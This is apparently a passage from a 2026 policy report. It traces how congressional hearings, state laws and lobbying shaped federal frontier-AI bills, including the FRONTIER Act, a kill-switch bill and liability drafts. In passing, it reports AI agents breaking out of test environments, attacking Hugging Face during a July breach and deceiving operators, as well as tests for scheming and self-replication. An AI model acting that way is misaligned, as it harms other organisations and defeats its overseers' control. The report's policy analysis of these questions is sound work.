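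Much lobbying also happens where researchers cannot see it. Federal lobbying disclosures list the client, the general subject and the amount spent, but not what the lobbyist said. OpenAI briefed several committees in private in April 2026, and if those briefings persuaded members to act, their actions could later appear to result from public testimony. If a company persuades a chair not to schedule a markup, the record shows that the bill did not advance but not the reason.

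Researchers have partial remedies. Comparing the same member across Congresses, as Park did, removes differences in personality. Researchers can also compare committees before and after a sudden change, such as the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment. Or they can trace where the ideas in a bill came from, which Lerner (2017) argues studies of legislation have neglected. The case for influence is fairly strong if a bill contains an unusual provision that a witness was the first to propose. It is much weaker for ideas that dozens of people had proposed, such as testing models before release.

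Research on AI policy has only begun to use such methods. Leach's close reading of the Senate's first series cannot show that the witnesses changed anyone's mind. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines public comments as a way for evidence to reach AI regulators. Anyone can usually comment on a proposed federal rule, so agencies do not choose who takes part the way committees choose witnesses. But comments may favour organizations that can afford to write long ones, and they concern agency decisions, not votes in Congress.

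## From testimony to bills and executive orders

By December 2026 members of Congress had put forward seven main proposals on frontier AI, and none had become law. Witnesses had asked for most of what the proposals contain at one hearing or another. But a sponsor could have found the same ideas in a state law, a lobbyist's memo or the news, so the overlap alone does not show that hearings shaped policy. Four questions help to separate these sources:

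1. Did a witness propose the idea before it appeared in a text?
2. Does the text or its sponsor cite the testimony?
3. Did the sponsor sit on the panel that heard it?
4. Is there a better explanation?

Almost any bill passes the first test, because the witnesses of 2023 alone proposed licences, tests, audits, accident reports, recalls and kill switches.

A bill's sponsor may also cite an event that did not prompt the bill. On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach of Hugging Face, Senator Mark Warner cited the incident while launching a package of AI bills, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. One of them, the AI AGENT Act, mainly concerns agents that shop online for consumers. Warner had published a draft of it on June 29, ten days before the breach began.

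### Who would enforce the seven proposals

| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025) | Energy Department | None among its main provisions |
| Great American AI Act draft (Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026), partly reworked as the FRONTIER Act (July) | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Overrides some of them |
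| Emergency-shutdown bill (Lieu and Moran, July 2026) | Department of Homeland Security, with rules from CISA | None reported |
| Senate talks (Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune, September 2026) | Undecided | Would override some of them |
| Cantwell's framework (October 2026) | Undecided; the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write the standards | None reported |
| CLAIM Act draft (Trahan, October 2026) | People harmed by AI agents, through the courts | None reported |
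| SAFE AI Act outline (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer, November 2026) | Federal government, with civil penalties | States could go further |

### The bill with the best claim to come from hearings

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act after running six hearings on AI together. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme, and developers who did not comply would face fines of at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Developers would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains.

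According to the bill's text, as published by Congress.wiki, the tests should look for potential as a weapon, the ability to self-replicate, scheming and automated AI development, among other things. In May 2023 Sam Altman had told the two senators that models should have to pass a test for whether they could copy themselves and escape. Two months later Dario Amodei described tests for whether models could help with biological weapons.

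The bill's approach to licences also suggests that the senators had listened to the testimony. Their 2023 framework would have required licences. The bill would instead require the department to test models first and then send Congress a plan, including any licensing requirements the results support. Amodei had warned the senators that regulation without good measurement would be a rubber stamp, and testing models before deciding on licences fits his advice.

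Some of the details came from sources other than the testimony. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI had already used 10²⁶ operations as a figure. Researchers, rather than the witnesses of 2023, made "scheming" a standard term. A 2024 Senate bill would have set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models.

In a September 2026 letter pressing congressional leaders for a vote, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had removed "lingering doubts" about the danger (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The hearings probably helped to shape the bill, but the senators evidently thought the recent breaches were the better argument for passing it.

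### A draft published on the day of a hearing

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act draft on June 4, 2026, the same day Andy Ogles's subcommittee discussed frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that people had long expected the 269-page draft, so it cannot have been a response to that day's testimony. Obernolte and Trahan also sit on the Energy and Commerce Committee, while Ogles's subcommittee is part of Homeland Security.

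The draft bill may have prompted a question at the hearing, rather than the hearing shaping the bill. Seth Magaziner mentioned draft legislation that would give the Commerce Department the main role in vetting models. He was probably referring to this draft, which would make CAISI, the department's testing unit, a permanent body with $100 million a year.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office sets out the main duties. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. CAISI would license private auditors, called independent verification organizations, and the largest developers would have to hire one. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. The draft would protect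 employees who report violations.

Much of this, including the auditors and the protection for employees, resembles what Helen Toner recommended to a House Judiciary subcommittee in May 2025, but state laws are a closer source. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, describes the draft as turning the leading state laws on transparency, auditing and whistleblowers into national standards.

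The draft's figures support that account. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. California's law uses nearly the same thresholds, according to Brookings, a think tank, and it has the same 15-day deadline for reports. Toner's advice was too general to be the source of those figures.

The draft also builds on bills developed under the House's AI task force, which Obernolte co-chaired and Trahan belonged to, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In April, Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had turned many of the task force's recommendations into a separate bill with more than 20 proposals (Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership*, 2026).

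Two smaller provisions match requests that members and witnesses made at hearings. The draft would extend the 2015 law on sharing threat information to 2035, as Shri Thanedar had urged in December 2025. It would also pay the maintainers of critical open-source software to improve security, which Jack Cable requested elsewhere in the Capitol that same day. His request can't have inspired the provision, because the draft was already public or about to be. He and the drafters were more likely responding to the same well-known problem.

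### What changed by July

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, says they developed it as part of the broader framework. Comparing the bill with the draft is a better test of the June hearing's effect than examining the draft alone, because the testimony could have influenced the changes.

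The biggest addition was a power for the Commerce Secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that the Secretary found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the bill from Lori Trahan's office. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

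The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The testimony at the June hearing is an unlikely source for this procedure, since no witness supported even mandatory vetting. A more likely source is the administration's decision later that month to restrict models from Anthropic and OpenAI without any published standard. The Act looks designed to prevent more restrictions of that kind as much as to stop a dangerous model.

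One part of the bill resembles Gary Marcus's testimony of May 2023, in which he called for outside reviewers to weigh benefits against harms before a company released a system to 100 million people. The bill's auditors would judge whether a developer had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. The similarity does not show that Marcus influenced the bill. Regulators weigh benefits against risks in many fields, including medicine, which Marcus used as his example, and neither sponsor was among the senators who heard him. The bill would also let a company release a model without the auditor's approval.

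Another part of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) goes against testimony by allowing the Commerce Department to raise the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. Altman had told senators in 2023 that they would have to adjust any such figure. As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

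None of the nine sections listed in the summary of the FRONTIER Act includes the draft's protection for employees who report violations. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, had described the company's security weaknesses to senators in 2024, and Toner had asked for this kind of protection in 2025. Its absence from the summary is some evidence that the hearings did not drive the bill.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as H.R. 9925, pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Solender reported in mid-September that Obernolte and Trahan were still promoting it.

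### The emergency-shutdown bill

Also on July 23, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would require the most powerful models to have a kill switch. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down or limit a model in certain emergencies, including a loss of control, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). CISA would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covered.

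Ignoring a shutdown order under one bill could bring a fine of up to $20 million a day, compared with up to $10 million a day for violating an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. Over 45 days, the fines could reach $900 million and $450 million respectively. The bills also conflict, because one gives the emergency power to Homeland Security and the other reserves it for Commerce.

Stuart Russell had proposed a kill switch to Blumenthal's subcommittee three years earlier. The idea was already old, though, and a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Lieu's statement referred to systems that "go rogue". The breach of Hugging Face had become public only the week before, which left little time to draft a bill, so the breach probably explains the federal bill's timing and publicity better than its contents.

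Moran's part in the bill is harder to explain by the breach alone, because he had asked at the China committee's hearing in June 2025 where the red line for automated AI research should be. Thirteen months later, he said that people must "keep the capability to control the technology we build." The hearing may have strengthened his interest, or he may have asked the question because he was already worried.

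A kill switch would have been of limited use in July, because OpenAI took a week to realize that its own agents were attacking Hugging Face. Nobody can order the right model shut down without knowing which one is responsible. In September, the bill was still waiting for a vote and Lieu was campaigning for it.

### The Senate's private talks

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, was meanwhile negotiating a bill with John Thune, the majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have or who would run the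 tests, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relied on a Reuters report citing Senate aides and others close to the talks.

Christina Montgomery of IBM recommended a standard of reasonable care to senators in May 2023, during a series of hearings in which Klobuchar took part. Marsha Blackburn included the same idea in a draft she published in March 2026, which would require developers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

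The power to block a release is closer to what Altman opposed in May 2025, when he told Cruz's committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Yet Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the most supportive company during the talks, while Anthropic, many Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the bill would let the industry police itself. OpenAI may have changed its position again. It may also see a large difference between requiring government approval for every powerful model and letting the government occasionally block one.

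On September 10, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described a "rocky road ahead" but still thought the bill was the most likely to advance that year. In early October, Thune was still working on the bill. The talks are hard to trace because the senators held them in private and had published no text.

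### Cantwell's principles

Maria Cantwell of Washington, the committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations. On October 7 she published six principles of her own. Under these principles, NIST would write safety standards, and no covered model could be released until an independent audit confirmed that it met those standards, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). Government and outside experts would keep testing models, and developers would report serious incidents.

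The standards would have to cover agents that escape from secure test environments. Chris Painter and Marius Hobbhahn had discussed such escapes at Hawley's hearing a week earlier, but Cantwell did not sit on that subcommittee and newspapers had covered the breach since July, so the requirement may not have come from their testimony. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reports that an aide said outside testers might be best placed to check whether agents deceive their operators. Hobbhahn's organization does this kind of testing, so the evaluators may have had some influence, through either the hearing or their published work.

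Cantwell's position had shifted considerably since earlier in 2026, when she co-sponsored a bill telling the government to develop voluntary testing standards. The summer's incidents are the most obvious explanation. Her framework had no legislative text and left the penalties to be decided later. But she is in line to chair the committee in January because Democrats won the midterm elections.

### A liability draft one week after a liability hearing

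Trahan released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on the same day as Cantwell's framework, according to Targeted News Service. Wu reported that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harmed them. Paul Ohm had suggested a similar right to sue at Hawley's hearing on September 30.

A week is little time to draft a bill, but several older texts could have served as templates. In 2025, Hawley and Dick Durbin had proposed a federal right to bring product liability claims over AI (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*). In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (2026) circulated a model bill that would treat an AI model's developer as its manufacturer and void contracts that shift the developer's liability to other businesses. It would also give courts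 a list of factors for deciding whether an AI model was defective, such as how well people could control it.

The White House also supported legal liability, and Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expected that support to lead to conflicts over who pays. The hearing had drawn reporters' attention to the question a week before Trahan offered an answer, which helped her even if Ohm had no influence on the draft.

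### An outline published before the hearing

The order of events in late 2026 also counts against the view that hearings produce new ideas. Sara Jacobs (D-CA), Celeste Maloy (R-UT) and Don Beyer (D-VA) published the outline of their SAFE AI Act on November 19, 13 days before Nancy Mace's hearing. The outline would require safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, and would give the government emergency authority over dangerous models.

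At the hearing, Morgan Plummer asked Congress for incident reports and better access for independent evaluators. Johnson reports that the SAFE AI Act would require incident reports and set up channels for companies to work with outside researchers. Three members had therefore already adopted the ideas Plummer was arguing for, but none of them sat on the subcommittees that heard him.

*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, gives the sponsors' reasons for the legislation. Jacobs said companies' models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. Beyer mentioned recent incidents and warnings from experts. None of the sponsors mentioned a hearing.

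Johnson reports that one provision would require companies to disclose how they use AI to carry out AI research, a subject that three witnesses had raised in testimony. In May 2025, Toner asked that companies disclose their internal use of AI. Mark Beall called automated research the red line that June, and Daniel Kokotajlo also raised the subject in September 2026. Witnesses ask for this kind of disclosure less often than for testing or audits, so the hearings may have helped to spread the idea, but all three also published their views elsewhere.

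Beyer was still asking experts to comment on the legislative text, so Plummer's testimony could change it. Plummer's employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, could also send comments directly to the sponsors.

### Tracing seven ideas

The table takes one central idea from each proposal. The last column gives the latest known status.

| Idea | Early testimony | Provision | Likeliest main source | Status |
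|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory government tests | Altman, Marcus and Amodei, 2023 | Energy Department tests models before release (Risk Evaluation Act) | The 2023 hearings, with later bills and research | Introduced in 2025; sponsors asking for a vote in September 2026 |
| Audited safety frameworks | Toner, May 2025 | Licensed auditors check the largest developers (Great American AI Act draft and FRONTIER Act) | State laws and the House task force | FRONTIER Act pending in committee |
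| Kill switch | Russell, July 2023 | Homeland Security can order a shutdown (Lieu and Moran's bill) | An old idea that the July breach made urgent | Introduced in July 2026 |
| Duty of care | Montgomery, May 2023 | Developers design models to prevent catastrophes (Senate talks) | Blackburn's draft or private negotiation | No text by mid-September; talks continuing in October |
| Outside approval before release | Marcus, May 2023 | Models must pass an audit against NIST standards (Cantwell's framework) | Cantwell's earlier work and the summer's incidents | Principles only |
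| Right to sue over agents | Ohm, September 2026 | Third parties can sue developers more easily (CLAIM Act) | Earlier liability bills and the July breach | Discussion draft |
| Disclosure of automated AI research | Toner, May 2025 | Developers disclose their practices (SAFE AI Act) | Uncertain; hearings may have helped | Outline published in November 2026 |

Every idea passes the first test, so passing it proves little. Only the Risk Evaluation Act clearly passes the third test as well, because its sponsors ran the hearings at which witnesses proposed its main provisions. Klobuchar and Moran also heard relevant testimony, but each was one of several people behind a proposal that probably had other sources.

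### Originating, advertising or arguing

Members of Congress use hearings more often to promote existing proposals than to develop new ones. Roll Call reported that Hawley used his September hearing to pitch a bill he had already announced. In June 2025 the leaders of the China committee promoted the No Adversarial AI Act on the day they introduced it. A sponsor who controls a hearing can choose the subject, invite sympathetic witnesses and attract reporters.

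Hearings also supply both sides with arguments. Members who want the SAFE AI Act can quote Plummer, while opponents can quote Neil Chilson, who urged Congress to use existing law first. Before Plummer testified, his employer, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had argued in its own plan that the government should do the checking itself at first, because a market of independent private auditors did not yet exist. That is a serious objection to the FRONTIER Act, which relies on such auditors from the start.

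Testimony can closely match a bill that came before it. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors access to the largest developers' unredacted records at any time. Two months after the bill was introduced, Hobbhahn asked senators for evaluators to have the same access as employees, so someone who knew only about the hearing might think the idea came from him.

These tests cannot detect a proposal that a hearing stopped. If a member dropped a plan for licences after Altman called them disastrous, there would be no text to trace.

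### State laws and preemption

Legislation in California, New York and Illinois has influenced the House proposals more visibly than any witness has. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) identifies transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting as the core of all three laws. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois's, signed in July 2026, is the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Illinois bill passed shortly before the draft Great American AI Act appeared.

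The strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that follow what the companies already did became law, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Some duties that the House bills took from state laws may therefore have begun as companies' voluntary safety policies. That makes them easier to comply with, but Congress could also pass them without changing the leading companies' behavior much.

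Federal preemption would decide whether states can keep setting stricter AI rules than the federal government. In March 2026 the White House and Republican leaders in Congress were already working on a law to override state AI rules, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026). Senator Blackburn's draft would have overridden some state rules but let states adopt stronger protections than those in federal law.

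The Great American AI Act draft would have overridden for three years every state law aimed specifically at the development of AI models. Beall had told the China committee in 2025 that Congress should ideally pass federal safeguards and override state laws together, and the draft did both. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state, and its president called it a "generational mistake". The House Democratic Commission on AI, which Lieu co-chairs, opposed the draft within hours. Industry and labour groups also opposed it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework so far, but one that would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

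The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. A state could not send its own auditors into OpenAI, but it could still forbid hospitals to let an AI agent switch off equipment without human approval, because that rule would cover the use of AI. Public opposition explains the narrower scope better than testimony does.

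According to the bill's summary, the clause bars "new" obligations but is also aimed at laws such as the three that states have already passed. A judge who read "new" literally might leave those laws standing. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this ambiguity, since Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

### The White House and the companies

The White House influences these proposals partly because the president can veto them. It was sceptical of strict requirements on companies when the Obernolte-Trahan draft came out, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). In September Trump called the danger of AI taking over the world a hoax, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not smother innovation. Sponsors who want a law before 2029 have to account for these views, whatever witnesses tell them.

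The executive order on testing frontier models shows that events can prompt an administration to act when testimony has not. In December 2025 Anthropic's Logan Graham asked House members for faster testing of models and better channels for sharing information, and the order provides for both. But Trump signed it only after Anthropic announced Mythos in April. Bullock says that announcement began a "remarkable shift" in the policy debate, above all within the administration. The order came days before Ogles's hearing on the same subject, so members and witnesses there could only comment on it.

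Companies can also reach Congress outside hearings. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2 and that Altman met congressional leaders the same week. Members had the company's detailed proposal two days before a hearing at which it did not testify.

Anthropic wrote a bill and had been circulating it confidentially in Congress until Politico published the text on October 16, 2026. The draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on that point was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

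Safety advocates called the text weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress, and a comparison supports them on two points. The FRONTIER Act would require auditors to hold a licence, and it would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model first and defend the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's version, the government would have to win in court before acting, which could take too long if a model was already out of control. Anthropic, which had itself faced a sudden federal restriction in June, argues that officials could otherwise stop a company's main product for weeks on a mistaken finding.

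Both drafts refer to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the FRONTIER Act did so three months before Politico published Anthropic's text. Anthropic may have borrowed the term from Congress, or both may have taken it from earlier private discussions. Jack Clark and Graham testified for Anthropic in 2025 but spoke mostly about testing in general. Details such as who must go to court first matter far more to a developer, and Anthropic had privately told members of Congress its preferences on them.
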